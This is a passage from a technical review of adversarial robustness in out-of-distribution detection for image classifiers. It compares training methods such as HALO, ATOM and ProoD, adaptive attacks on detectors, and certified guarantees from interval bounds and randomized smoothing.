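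Tuning HALO for one type of detector attack seems to sacrifice very little protection against the other. When Lyons Keenan and colleagues tuned the weights of the two stability terms for one attack, the average AUROC against it rose by at most 0.006 over the default weight of 3 on both terms, without falling against the other attack. Even these gains are doubtful, because results in a separate experiment with the default weights varied between runs by a standard deviation of 0.002 to 0.003, and picking the best of many combinations tends to favour lucky ones. On house numbers, the network tuned for ID→OOD attacks did better against OOD→ID attacks than the network tuned for them.

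Raising one weight far above the other eventually lowered robustness even against the attack it was supposed to help with, which a simple trade-off would not predict. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suspect that a lopsided objective keeps the network from learning to classify well, which detection also requires.

Doubling the weights of both stability terms to 6 improved the AUROC under two-sided attacks but lowered it under either one-sided attack, probably because the network was worse at detection before any attack. A developer who expects an attacker to alter only mailboxes would therefore choose different weights from one preparing for two-sided attacks.

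Other methods may face a sharper conflict, since altering ID images made the detector of Botschen and colleagues much worse.

### Unfamiliar outliers and other kinds of change

Training can't include every object that someone might photograph, and protection varies widely between OOD sets. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, one version of RATIO had an average AUROC of 0.545 across six OOD test sets when Augustin and colleagues altered the images. It scored 0.975 and 0.675 on the two sets of noise, but averaged 0.405 on the four sets of photographs and scored 0.289 on one of them, CIFAR-10.

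Changing the training outliers can help even without an attack. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, ATOM accepted 32.3% of unaltered OOD images when its training outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, and 15.5% when they were small ImageNet pictures instead.

An attacker can also change an image by more than a per-pixel budget allows. Chen and colleagues made 75 versions of each OOD image by applying 15 common kinds of corruption, such as blur and fog, at five strengths. They kept the version that the detector scored as most in-distribution. They also combined corruption with a gradient attack on the pixels. The table gives the share of OOD images that the detector accepted at the 95% threshold.

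| ID data | Training | Unaltered | Corrupted | Pixel attack | Corruption and pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | 3.7% | 56.3% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ATOM without attacks in training | 1.9% | 30.6% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ATOM with randomly chosen outliers | 2.7% | 42.3% | 44.3% | 65.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | ATOM | 1.7% | 25.3% | 20.6% | 38.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure | 49.2% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
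| CIFAR-100 | ATOM | 32.3% | 93.2% | 38.7% | 93.4% |

On CIFAR-10, ATOM also protects against corruptions it never trained on. Most of this protection comes from choosing hard outliers, since the version trained without attacks does nearly as well on corrupted images. Resistance to the pixel attack, however, depends on altering the outliers during training.

ATOM does much worse on CIFAR-100, where it withstands most pixel attacks but accepts 93.2% of corrupted images. An attacker who tried a few dozen filters, without computing any gradients, would therefore succeed more often than one who used pixel attacks. Resisting each kind of change separately also evidently doesn't guarantee resistance to both at once. With house numbers as the ID data, the best version of ATOM accepted 5.5% of corrupted images and 7.0% of images under the pixel attack, but 96.3% when Chen and colleagues combined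 the two.

All of these tests alter only OOD images. An attacker could also use the same corruptions, such as blur or fog, to make the detector reject an image of a stop sign as OOD, even though it still shows a stop sign.

Changing the detection score after training can also reduce protection somewhat. HALO's training acts on the softmax output. With GEN or the energy score, its average AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.911 without an attack and 0.627 under a two-sided attack. With the relative Mahalanobis score, the averages were 0.832 and 0.596. The 0.596 is probably too high, because the attacks targeted the evenness of the output rather than the distances that the Mahalanobis score uses.

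### Larger and more varied datasets

Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested HALO with textures as the OOD images and several kinds of ID data, which makes the effect of the ID data easier to see. They also trained it on only the first 25 or 50 classes of CIFAR-100. The perturbation budget was 8/255, except for TinyImageNet, where it was 2/255.

| ID data | Classes | No attack | ID altered | OOD altered | Both altered |
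|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 43 | 0.998 | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.943 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 0.961 | 0.854 | 0.874 | 0.706 |
| CIFAR-100, part | 25 | 0.820 | 0.618 | 0.624 | 0.405 |
| CIFAR-100, part | 50 | 0.790 | 0.545 | 0.557 | 0.330 |
| CIFAR-100, all | 100 | 0.799 | 0.554 | 0.567 | 0.336 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 0.712 | 0.580 | 0.578 | 0.442 |

The number of classes explains little of the decline. Traffic signs have more classes than CIFAR-10 but are far easier to protect, while just 25 classes of CIFAR-100 are much harder to protect than CIFAR-10. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest that the size of the dataset or the variety of its images may matter more. CIFAR-100 has only a tenth as many training images per class as CIFAR-10. The experiment kept all the images of each selected class, so a shortage of examples per class could still be the cause.

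With all of CIFAR-100 as the ID data, none of the seven methods compared reached the chance-level AUROC of 0.5 under a two-sided attack on any of five OOD sets. TRADES, which doesn't train on outliers, scored highest at 0.339. HALO stayed slightly above chance under one-sided attacks on four of the sets. When the OOD images came from CIFAR-10, every method fell below chance under either one-sided attack, and TRADES did better than HALO.

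The AROS and ATD papers report two-sided results above chance with CIFAR-100 as the ID data. The disagreement about ATD is even larger on TinyImageNet. Azizmalayeri and colleagues report a two-sided AUROC of 0.635 at 4/255, while the retest by Lyons Keenan and colleagues averages 0.295 at half that budget. The two versions of ATD already differed widely on unaltered images, averaging 0.883 in the original paper and 0.574 in the retest. The choice of OOD images may explain part of this difference, but the published results don't show how much.

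Altering outliers during training can even make detection worse at this scale. In the TinyImageNet tests by Azizmalayeri and colleagues, ALOE with the MSP had an AUROC of 0.080 against altered OOD images, while HAT, which trains only on ID images, had 0.376.

### The price of defending everything

This training lowers accuracy on ordinary images. In tests by Augustin and colleagues, the more accurate version of RATIO classified 93.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 96.2% for an ordinary network. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 74.4% and 81.5%. HALO, which trains against attacks with the larger budget of 8/255, reached 84.2% on CIFAR-10 and 60.5% on CIFAR-100.

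Most of this loss comes from defending the classifier. RATIO also defended the detector, but it was about as accurate on CIFAR-10 as adversarial training of the classifier alone, both with and without an attack. HALO without its helper term was more accurate than TRADES on unaltered images (83.4% compared with 80.6%) and nearly as robust. Giving HALO's outlier terms more weight improves detection but slightly lowers accuracy. Botschen and colleagues altered only outliers and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy, but they didn't train against attacks on the classifier or on ID images.

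Detection of unaltered out-of-distribution images suffers more. At the 95% threshold, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, HALO accepted 18.8% of house numbers, 43.0% of handwritten digits and 42.0% of scenery images. Outlier exposure, trained on the same outliers, accepted 1.2%, 2.4% and 28.1%, respectively. HALO did slightly better on textures, accepting 16.4% compared with 18.1%. Someone who expects many unfamiliar images and few attackers may reasonably prefer outlier exposure.

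Training also takes much more computation. HALO runs ten PGD steps on every ID image and every outlier before it updates the weights, so it needs more than twenty passes through the network where ordinary training needs one. It also needs a second, undefended network to supply labels for the helper term. On one H100, a fast data-centre processor, training a small network took an hour and a quarter. A larger run with about 500,000 extra images took 23 hours. The larger run raised the average AUROC on unaltered images from 0.911 to 0.933, but the two-sided average fell slightly, from 0.618 to 0.608.

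## Can an out-of-distribution detector catch attacks on the classifier?

When someone alters a photograph of a stop sign so that the classifier labels it "yield", the detector can still reject the picture. Researchers disagree about whether it should, so whether a result counts as a success can depend on the team's definition.

### Is an altered stop sign still in-distribution?

Chen and colleagues consider a slightly altered image of a stop sign in-distribution, because they assume that a small perturbation never changes what an image is. The detector should therefore accept the image, and the classifier should label it a stop sign.

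Other researchers want the detector to reject any input the classifier is likely to get wrong, including altered signs. In 2018, Lee and colleagues presented the Mahalanobis score as a way to detect both OOD images and attacks on the classifier. Karunanayake and colleagues point out that the method needs different parameters for the two tasks, so it isn't quite one detector with one threshold.

*Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) mixes the two positions. It describes attacked images as altered ID data, but its experiments count a detector as right when it rejects them. Its definition also requires the attack to change the network's attention map, a heatmap of the regions that most affect the network's answer. This condition helps little, because almost any change to the pixels alters the heatmap slightly.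 DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary, changed the class of every image but left many heatmaps nearly the same.

Karunanayake and colleagues call the broader goal unified robustness, meaning a single method that handles both OOD images and attacks on the classifier. With $g(x) = 1$ for "accept" and 0 for "reject", they write it as

$$f(x+\delta) = f(x)\;\text{ for all } \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon, \qquad g(x) = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x \text{ is ID}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

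The detector $g$ appears only with unaltered images, so the formula doesn't define the correct output for an altered stop sign. The term also covers methods that detect both kinds of input instead of classifying the altered ones correctly. The argument for a single method is that it would be simpler to secure, cheaper to run and easier to maintain than two defences. These advantages don't establish whether one score can detect both kinds of input.

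The table shows how each definition judges the detector when it receives an altered stop sign.

| Classifier's answer | Detector's verdict | If the sign counts as ID | If the sign counts as OOD | Effect on the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "stop" | accepts | right | wrong | It stops |
| "stop" | rejects | wrong | right | It loses a correct answer |
| "yield" | accepts | right | wrong | It acts on a wrong answer |
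| "yield" | rejects | wrong | right | It discards a wrong answer |

The definitions disagree in every row. But the car misreads the sign only when the classifier is wrong and the detector accepts the image. How often both happen doesn't depend on how anyone labels the sign, so that frequency is the better figure for comparing whole systems.

Rejecting altered signs is the best available outcome when the classifier has no defence, because it gets most of them wrong. But if adversarial training has taught the classifier to classify most of them correctly, a detector that rejects them loses that benefit.

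### What detectors reject at 1/255

To support their definition, Chen and colleagues attacked the classifier with ten steps of PGD at a budget of 1/255 and measured what share of the altered images each detector rejected. The threshold accepted 95% of unaltered ID images, so a detector that treated altered and unaltered images alike would reject about 5% of both. Nine detectors rejected 4.0% to 13.0% of the altered images on CIFAR-10 and 0.06% to 8.1% on CIFAR-100.

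They conclude that the altered images are closer to ID than to OOD. The low rejection rates alone don't show this, because a poor detector accepts almost everything. On CIFAR-100, for example, the MSP also accepts 82% of unaltered OOD images. Outlier exposure on CIFAR-10 gives better evidence, since it rejects more than 95% of unaltered OOD images but only 12.2% of the altered ID images. Still, a detector's responses don't settle which images it should reject.

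The paper also reports the classifiers' accuracy under the same kind of attack. The share of misclassified images minus the share of rejected images gives a lower limit on how often the system accepts a wrong answer. The limit assumes that every rejected image was also misclassified, which favours the detector. The figures are for CIFAR-10.

| Training | Score | Misclassified | Rejected | Wrong and accepted, at least |
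|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | MSP | 74.6% | 10.8% | 63.9% |
| Ordinary | ODIN | 74.6% | 4.0% | 70.6% |
| Ordinary | Mahalanobis | 74.6% | 7.1% | 67.5% |
| Outlier exposure | MSP | 71.1% | 12.2% | 58.8% |
| ADV | MSP | 15.2% | 7.7% | 7.5% |
| ALOE | MSP | 16.0% | 8.9% | 7.1% |

Adding a detector to the undefended classifier prevents at most one error in seven, while adversarial training of the classifier prevents about four in five without a detector.

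On CIFAR-100, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) detector rejected altered images about one-eightieth as often as unaltered ones. An attack on the classifier tends to produce a wrong answer with high confidence, while an ordinary CIFAR-100 network often has low confidence on unaltered photographs, so the MSP rates the altered images as more in-distribution than the originals.

### Sixteen detectors against a stronger attack

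In a larger test in 2024, Lorenz and colleagues attacked undefended classifiers and scored the altered images with 16 detectors that work on a trained network without retraining it. PGD, with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, changed the predicted class of more than 99.8% of images on both datasets. The AUROCs below measure how well each detector separates unaltered ID images from attacked ones, so a value near 1 means that the detector catches the attack.

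| Score | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, DeepFool | ImageNet, PGD | ImageNet, DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.436 | 0.869 | 0.041 | 0.608 |
| Energy | 0.396 | 0.847 | 0.001 | 0.638 |
| KNN | 0.692 | 0.858 | 0.557 | 0.581 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.845 | 0.796 | 0.9995 | 0.492 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.858 | 0.952 | 0.651 |

The energy score has an AUROC of 0.001 on ImageNet, so nearly every attacked image scores higher than nearly every unaltered one. PGD uses its whole perturbation budget to raise the loss, which moves the image far past the class boundary and makes the largest logit very large.

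The Mahalanobis score gives almost the opposite result on the same images. Its AUROC is 0.9995, so a threshold that accepts 95% of unaltered images rejects at least 99% of the attacked ones. This is nearly perfect detection if attacked images count as OOD, but if they count as ID, the detector is wrong to reject them.

DeepFool stops close to the decision boundary, where the two largest logits are nearly equal. On CIFAR-10, this lowers the top probability enough for the MSP to catch many of the attacked images. The MSP works less well on ImageNet, presumably because a network with a thousand classes often assigns a low top probability to unaltered photographs too. The Mahalanobis score drops to chance on ImageNet, probably because such a small perturbation barely changes the features.

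How far an attack goes therefore determines which detector catches it. A system could add an upper limit on the energy score to catch images that look too familiar, but an attacker could stay under that limit by stopping sooner.

Lorenz and colleagues judge all 16 detectors inadequate, with the two Mahalanobis scores only partly detecting attacks. They also observe that detectors tend to do well on either attacked images or ordinary OOD images, but rarely on both. The Mahalanobis score fits that pattern: in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, it was by far the weakest of the three standard scores on ordinary OOD images from ImageNet-200.

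### Combining three signals

If different attacks leave different traces, a detector that looks for several traces might do better. *TriScore*, from October 2026, tests this idea with three signals from one undefended network:

- the energy score, after subtracting each class's average logit;
- the gap between the largest logit and the average of the next four, relative to how quickly that gap changes with the features, which estimates how close the image is to a class boundary;
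- how much the class probabilities change when the image is flipped or slightly cropped.

The detector compares each signal with its usual range on ID images and gives more weight to whichever is most unusual.

Across ten attacks on the classifier, the combined score has the highest average AUROC of 16 methods on each of four ImageNet networks, but the averages are only 0.621 to 0.720. With a threshold that rejects 5% of unaltered images, the detector rejects 6.4% to 13.2% of attacked ones. Chen and colleagues found a similar range on CIFAR-10 in 2020, though with a different attack and a smaller budget.

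These figures depend heavily on how the attack was run. For the energy score on a ResNet-50 under PGD at 4/255, *TriScore* reports an AUROC of 0.494, while Lorenz and colleagues measured 0.001. The two papers nearly agree on the single-step attack (0.735 and 0.744) and on DeepFool (0.610 and 0.638). The PGD results probably differ because the repeated steps pushed the images further in one test than in the other.

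### An attacker who knows about the detector

In all of these tests, the attacker ignores the detector. Song and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of it in 2020. Their attack starts from an OOD image, such as a mailbox, and aims to make the system accept it as a chosen class $T$. With a score that is higher for familiar images, the objective is

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; \left[-\log p_T(x+\delta) \;-\; \lambda\, S(x+\delta)\right]$$

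The first term is the usual loss for reaching class $T$. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, rewards a high detection score. They tried several values of $\lambda$ and reported the best results.

The table shows how often the attack succeeded at 8/255 with an ordinary classifier and CIFAR-10 as the ID data. An attack succeeds only if the detector accepts the input and the classifier assigns it the chosen class.

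| Detector | Digits | VOC12 | ImageNet | Internet photographs | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Mahalanobis | 93.6% | 93.6% | 87.1% | 96.8% | 0.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 99.2% | 99.5% | 100.0% | 99.8% | 71.2% |
| Network Agnostophobia | 99.5% | 96.3% | 97.1% | 99.4% | 45.8% |
| Autoencoder | 0.0% | 88.2% | 82.5% | 99.2% | 0.0% |
| Deep-SVDD | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 100.0% | 99.0% |

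The last two detectors don't use the classifier's network. One uses an autoencoder to compress and rebuild each image, and rejects images that the autoencoder rebuilds badly. The other, Deep-SVDD, draws a sphere around the features that its own network computes for ID images. The attacker therefore has to fool two separate networks with one perturbation, but still succeeds at least 82% of the time on photographs. The autoencoder was weak even before any attack, accepting more than half of the ImageNet photographs. It rejected every digit and noise image, but an attacker who can choose the starting image would use a photograph.

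Requiring a particular class barely lowers this attacker's success rate. On photographs, the share of images that a detector accepted in the chosen class was at most 1.8 percentage points below the share that it accepted in any class. The same requirement made attacks on adversarially trained classifiers much harder.

### How much weight to give the detector

*TriScore* applies the same idea to ID images. The attacker starts from an image like the stop sign and wants any wrong class, so the attack raises the classifier's loss and the detection score together. Before adding the two gradients, it scales them to equal length, so $\lambda$ alone sets the balance between them:

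$$d = \frac{\nabla_x\left(-\log p_y\right)}{\left\|\nabla_x \left(-\log p_y\right)\right\|} + \lambda\,\frac{\nabla_x S}{\left\|\nabla_x S\right\|}$$

With $\lambda = 0$, the attack targets only the classifier. The test used 2,000 ImageNet photographs per network, a budget of 4/255 and 40 steps. The table gives the share of images that the classifier mislabeled and the detector accepted, with a threshold that rejects 5% of unaltered images.

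| Network | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.25$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 1$ | $\lambda = 2$ | $\lambda = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% | 95.3% | 70.7% | 26.2% | 24.2% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% | 97.1% | 87.4% | 17.6% | 14.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 82.4% | 86.5% | 80.6% | 24.7% | 20.2% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 31.0% | 21.6% |

The detector is useful against the pure classifier attack, especially on Swin-T, where only 16.3% of images are misclassified and accepted. Nearly all the others must have been misclassified and rejected, because even at the best $\lambda$, when the attack also targets the score, it changes the class of at least 99.7% of the images that the network first got right. The detector may reject these images because it flips or crops them, which weakens a perturbation computed for one exact picture.

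This success is hard to reconcile with the 6.8% rejection rate for Swin-T over the ten attacks in the main test. If the detector had rejected 84% of the PGD images there, its AUROC under PGD would have been at least 0.79, but the paper reports 0.629. The pure classifier attack in the sweep must have produced images that were more unusual than those PGD produced in the main test. Protection that varies this much with the details of an attack is unreliable, even when the attacker doesn't know about the detector.

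A modest weight on the detection score removes nearly all of the protection, but a large weight makes the attack fail again, because the easiest way to make a stop sign look more familiar is to make it look more like a stop sign. The earlier example, with logits of (4, 1, 0) for "stop", "yield" and "speed limit", shows why. Suppose the attacker could move the logits directly and the energy score were the whole detector. The energy score rises fastest in the direction (0.936, 0.047, 0.017), which is almost entirely a rise in "stop". The loss rises fastest in the direction (−0.064, 0.047, 0.017), which lowers "stop" and raises the others. Scaling both directions to length 1 and adding them gives a step that changes the two leading logits as follows.

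| $\lambda$ | Change in "stop" | Change in "yield" | Gain of "yield" over "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.79 | +0.58 | +1.37 |
| 0.5 | −0.29 | +0.60 | +0.89 |
| 1 | +0.21 | +0.63 | +0.42 |
| 2 | +1.21 | +0.68 | −0.53 |

Above a weight of about 1.44, "stop" gains faster than "yield", so the attack only makes the network more certain of the correct answer. In the real tests, the attack's success also collapsed as the weight rose from 1 to 2. The match is partly luck, because the real attack changes pixels and the real detector combines three signals.

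The conflict disappears once "yield" has overtaken "stop". At (1, 4, 0), raising "yield" increases the energy score fastest and also increases the classifier's loss. The attack therefore has to favour changing the class only until the image crosses the boundary, which helps explain why weights of 0.25 to 0.5 work best.

At $\lambda = 4$, the attack achieves almost nothing. Its joint success rate against the ResNet-50 is 24.2%, but the network misclassified 24% of the 2,000 photographs even before the attack. For the other three networks, the joint success rates are also close to the original error rates of 15%, 20% and 19%. Most of the remaining images presumably passed the detector and were still classified correctly.

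The sweep ran the attack only once per image, so a more thorough attacker might do even better. *TriScore* states that the detector is not robust to attackers who target it, and limits its claims to attackers who don't.

### When a detector adds protection

An attacker who needs a wrong class and an accepted image can't succeed more often than either condition holds:

$$P(\text{wrong and accepted}) \;\le\; \min\left\{P(\text{wrong}),\, P(\text{accepted})\right\}$$

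A robust classifier therefore limits the joint attack regardless of the detector. If attacks within the budget can make the classifier wrong on at most 15% of images, joint attacks can succeed on at most 15%. A detector sets a similar limit only if it keeps rejecting altered images when the attack targets it, and the detector in *TriScore* did not. At the best weights, it rejected between 1% and 15% of the images that the classifier had originally classified correctly.

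Keeping the choice of detector secret offers little protection. Five simpler detectors, including MSP, energy and GEN, each accepted at least 99% of the images that fooled the combined score, although the attack had not targeted them separately.

Training a detector to resist ID→OOD attacks makes it less useful for catching attacks on the classifier. ALOE and HALO both learn to give confident outputs for altered ID images, so that the detector accepts them. On CIFAR-10, ALOE rejected 8.9% of the images altered by a classifier attack, compared with 12.2% for outlier exposure. This is intended if altered images count as ID, and it is reasonable because ALOE's classifier labels 84% of them correctly. But pairing such a detector with an undefended classifier would produce a system that accepts altered images and misclassifies them.

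## What can be proved about each kind of robustness?

A failed attack does not prove robustness, because a better attack might succeed. A certificate proves that no permitted perturbation works, whatever method the attacker uses.

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, show that failed attacks can be misleading evidence of robustness. They attacked published ATOM networks whose developers had reported near-perfect robustness at 8/255. With a budget of only 0.01 of the brightness range (about 2.5/255), their attacks reduced the CIFAR-10 network's AUROC to 0.144 on altered CIFAR-100 images.

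The AUROC under the worst possible attack on OOD images lies between the guaranteed AUROC, which is computed from proven upper bounds on the scores, and the AUROC measured under an actual attack. The gap between these limits can be wide. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) trained a network on handwritten digits and tested it on letters, with an attack budget of 0.3. The guaranteed AUROC was 0.033 and the attacked AUROC was 0.538.

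### Two different certificates

A classifier certificate covers an ID image $x$, such as a stop sign, and a detector certificate usually covers an OOD image $x'$, such as a mailbox:

$$f(x+\delta) = f(x)\;\text{ for all } \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon \qquad\qquad \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} S(x'+\delta) < \tau$$

Under Karunanayake and colleagues' definition, a robust detector must also keep accepting every altered ID image. Most certified detectors don't cover that case.

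Neither certificate implies the other, because they cover different images and different outputs. Even if the predicted class stayed the same under every small change to the mailbox image, the image's detector score could still rise, and an upper bound on that score doesn't prevent an attack from changing the predicted class of a real sign.

*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) reports the classification accuracy of GOOD and ProoD, two CIFAR-10 systems with certified out-of-distribution detection. They classified 90.1% and 95.5% of unaltered images correctly, respectively. Under AutoAttack, their accuracy fell to 11.7% and 2.7% at a perturbation size of 2/255, and to almost zero at 8/255.

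### Intervals instead of pixel values

Both systems get their proofs from interval bound propagation. It replaces each pixel value with the range that the budget allows, then computes a range for every unit in the network, layer by layer. Let $W^+$ and $W^-$ contain the positive and negative weights of a layer. The upper limits are

$$\overline{z}_k = \text{ReLU}\left(W_k^+\,\overline{z}_{k-1} + W_k^-\,\underline{z}_{k-1} + b_k\right)$$

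and swapping $\overline{z}_{k-1}$ and $\underline{z}_{k-1}$ gives the lower limits. ReLU is a common activation function that replaces negative values with zero.

An image has two pixel values, $x_1 = 0.5$ and $x_2 = 0.4$, and an attack can change each by at most 0.1, so $x_1$ stays between 0.4 and 0.6 and $x_2$ between 0.3 and 0.5. If the network computes $a = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $b = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$, and outputs $2a - b$, then $a$ lies between 0 and 0.3, $b$ lies between 0.7 and 1.1, and the output is at most $2 \times 0.3 - 0.7 = -0.1$.

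The true maximum is −0.3. The bound is higher because it combines the largest $a$, which requires $x_1 = 0.6$, with the smallest $b$, which requires $x_1 = 0.4$. The proof is valid but loose, and in a deep network the looseness accumulates with each layer. Training can reduce it by favouring weights that keep the intervals narrow.

### GOOD: a cap on confidence around outliers

GOOD, short for guaranteed out-of-distribution detection, applies this to the classifier itself. Bitterwolf and colleagues compute an upper limit $d_{kl}$ on the difference between each pair of logits, $z_k - z_l$, which gives a cap on the MSP:

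$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} S_{\text{MSP}}(x'+\delta) \;\le\; \max_k \frac{1}{\sum_{l=1}^{K} e^{-d_{kl}}}$$

With ten classes, if no logit can exceed another by more than 1, the confidence in any class is at most $1/(1+9e^{-1})$, or about 0.23. For a photograph of a chimpanzee, one CIFAR-10 network provably assigns no class a confidence above 0.227 under any perturbation within a budget of 0.01.

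The training loss is the usual classification loss plus a loss on the largest $d_{kl}$ around each outlier. The table shows results when the second loss covers the whole budget for only the outliers with the lowest bounds. For the rest, it covers just the unaltered image. CIFAR-10 is the ID data, CIFAR-100 is the OOD data, and the budget is 0.01.

| Outliers with a worst-case loss | Accuracy | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attacked | AUROC, guaranteed |
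|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.8% | 0.929 | 0.225 | 0 |
| 80% | 90.1% | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |
| 100% | 90.1% | 0.700 | 0.547 | 0.542 |

A stronger guarantee makes ordinary detection much worse here, partly because the training outliers still included pictures of CIFAR-10 classes. Forcing low confidence around those pictures also lowers confidence on ID images. When the ID data were house numbers, which are easier to tell apart from the outliers, the fully trained version had a guaranteed AUROC of 0.973 on CIFAR-100 images at a budget of 0.03.

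GOOD loses little classification accuracy. It correctly classified 96.3% of unaltered house numbers and about 90% of CIFAR-10 images. Bitterwolf and colleagues compare this with classifiers that other researchers had certified on ID images using intervals, which reached 85.2% and 71.2% respectively. GOOD probably loses less accuracy because its worst-case loss applies only to outliers.

But GOOD doesn't scale well. It needs fairly shallow networks to keep the intervals narrow, and when Meinke and colleagues tried to train it on CIFAR-100, accuracy stayed below 25%.

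### ProoD: a certified gate on an ordinary classifier

ProoD avoids the problem by certifying a separate, small network. This discriminator outputs $q(x)$, the probability that an image is ID. An ordinary classifier outputs class probabilities $p_c(x)$, and the system combines the two:

$$\hat{p}_c(x) = q(x)\,p_c(x) + \frac{1-q(x)}{K}$$

Since $p_c$ can't exceed 1, a cap on $q$ gives a cap on the final confidence:

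$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\hat{p}_c(x'+\delta) \;\le\; \frac{1}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} q(x'+\delta)$$

Suppose there are ten classes and interval propagation shows that $q$ is at most 0.2 around an image of a mailbox. The confidence is then at most 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28, even if the attacker makes the classifier completely certain of "stop".

Meinke and colleagues first train the five-layer discriminator, using unaltered in-distribution images and worst-case bounds on its output around outliers. They then freeze it and train the classifier with outlier exposure on the combined output. The classifier can be any depth because the proof doesn't depend on its weights.

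The formula also limits the confidence on real signs. If $q$ is 0.5 for a stop sign, the system's confidence is at most 0.55. The discriminator often gives ID images low values because its training treats ID images and worst-case outliers as equally common. Meinke and colleagues compensate by adding a constant (3 for CIFAR-10) to its output before the final sigmoid. This raises the stop sign's limit from 0.55 to 0.96, but also the mailbox's from 0.28 to 0.85.

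A separate proof covers inputs far from all data. Hein and colleagues showed that ordinary ReLU networks become almost completely confident when an input is scaled up without limit. ProoD's discriminator has only negative weights in its last layer, so scaling up an input in nearly any direction drives the discriminator's output to zero and ProoD's confidence to $1/K$. Real images can't be scaled up without limit because pixel values have a maximum, and Franco and colleagues note that this property doesn't necessarily improve detection.

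### Proven and measured figures

Meinke and colleagues tested several methods with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data. They altered only the OOD images, with a budget of 0.01. "Robust classifier" is another team's adversarially trained network. A zero in the last column means only that there is no proof.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attacked | AUROC, guaranteed |
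|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACET | 93.4% | 0.860 | 0.040 | 0 |
| ATOM | 93.6% | 0.783 | 0.217 | 0 |
| GOOD, 80% | 87.4% | 0.767 | 0.571 | 0.471 |
| ProoD's discriminator alone | – | 0.629 | 0.578 | 0.571 |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 0.898 | 0.468 | 0.461 |
| Robust classifier | 87.4% | 0.827 | 0.753 | 0 |
| Robust classifier with ProoD | 87.4% | 0.829 | 0.756 | 0.143 |

On unaltered images, ProoD performs almost as well as outlier exposure, which had an accuracy of 94.9% and an AUROC of 0.911 in the same test. ProoD's proof is also tight, since no attack could lower its AUROC by more than another 0.007. At 8/255, the guaranteed AUROC is still 0.392.

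But these guarantees are of little practical use at the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of in-distribution images. ProoD is only proved to accept at most 99.9% of the altered images at that threshold, and the attack got 99.7% accepted. A mailbox whose confidence is capped at 0.85 scores lower than a sign at 0.99, which helps the AUROC, but the threshold has to be low enough to accept much less certain signs, so the mailbox can be accepted too.

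The robust classifier resists the known attacks far better than ProoD does, but it has no proven guarantee. Adding ProoD to it provides only a weak guarantee, probably because a robust classifier is less confident on ID images, so fewer of them score above the caps.

### What the detector's proof leaves open

ProoD multiplies every class probability by the same $q$ and adds the same amount to each, so it never changes which class is most probable. An attack that makes the classifier label a "stop" sign as "yield" therefore does the same to the whole system. For the same reason, attaching ProoD to the robust classifier preserved that classifier's accuracy of 58.5% under attack at 8/255. That accuracy was measured rather than proved, so the combined system has a proof for OOD images but none for the class it assigns to an altered sign.

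ID→OOD attacks also remain possible because the discriminator, like ATOM, isn't trained on altered ID images. Meinke and colleagues chose not to cover this case because they didn't want to reduce performance on ID images.

### Averaging over noisy copies

Randomized smoothing can certify the class, the detection score or both, and it works with any network. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an image and averages the outputs. If the averaged probability of the top class is $p > 1/2$, the class of the smoothed classifier can't change under any perturbation with a Euclidean length below

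$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.9$, $R$ is 0.32. In a small colour image with 3,072 values, this covers every change of up to about 1.5/255 per value.

An averaged score between 0 and 1, such as the MSP, has limits in both directions. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, give a general form. For a perturbation of length at most $r$, the averaged score $\bar{S}$ satisfies

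$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\bar{S}(x)) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right) \le \bar{S}(x+\delta) \le \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\bar{S}(x)) + \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

With $r = \sigma$, a mailbox with an average score of 0.30 can reach at most 0.68, and a stop sign at 0.95 can fall no lower than 0.74. A threshold of 0.7 would therefore withstand both detector attacks on these two images. An early paper, *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues, 2020), used smoothing to certify ID-or-OOD decisions for networks that output a distribution over class probabilities.

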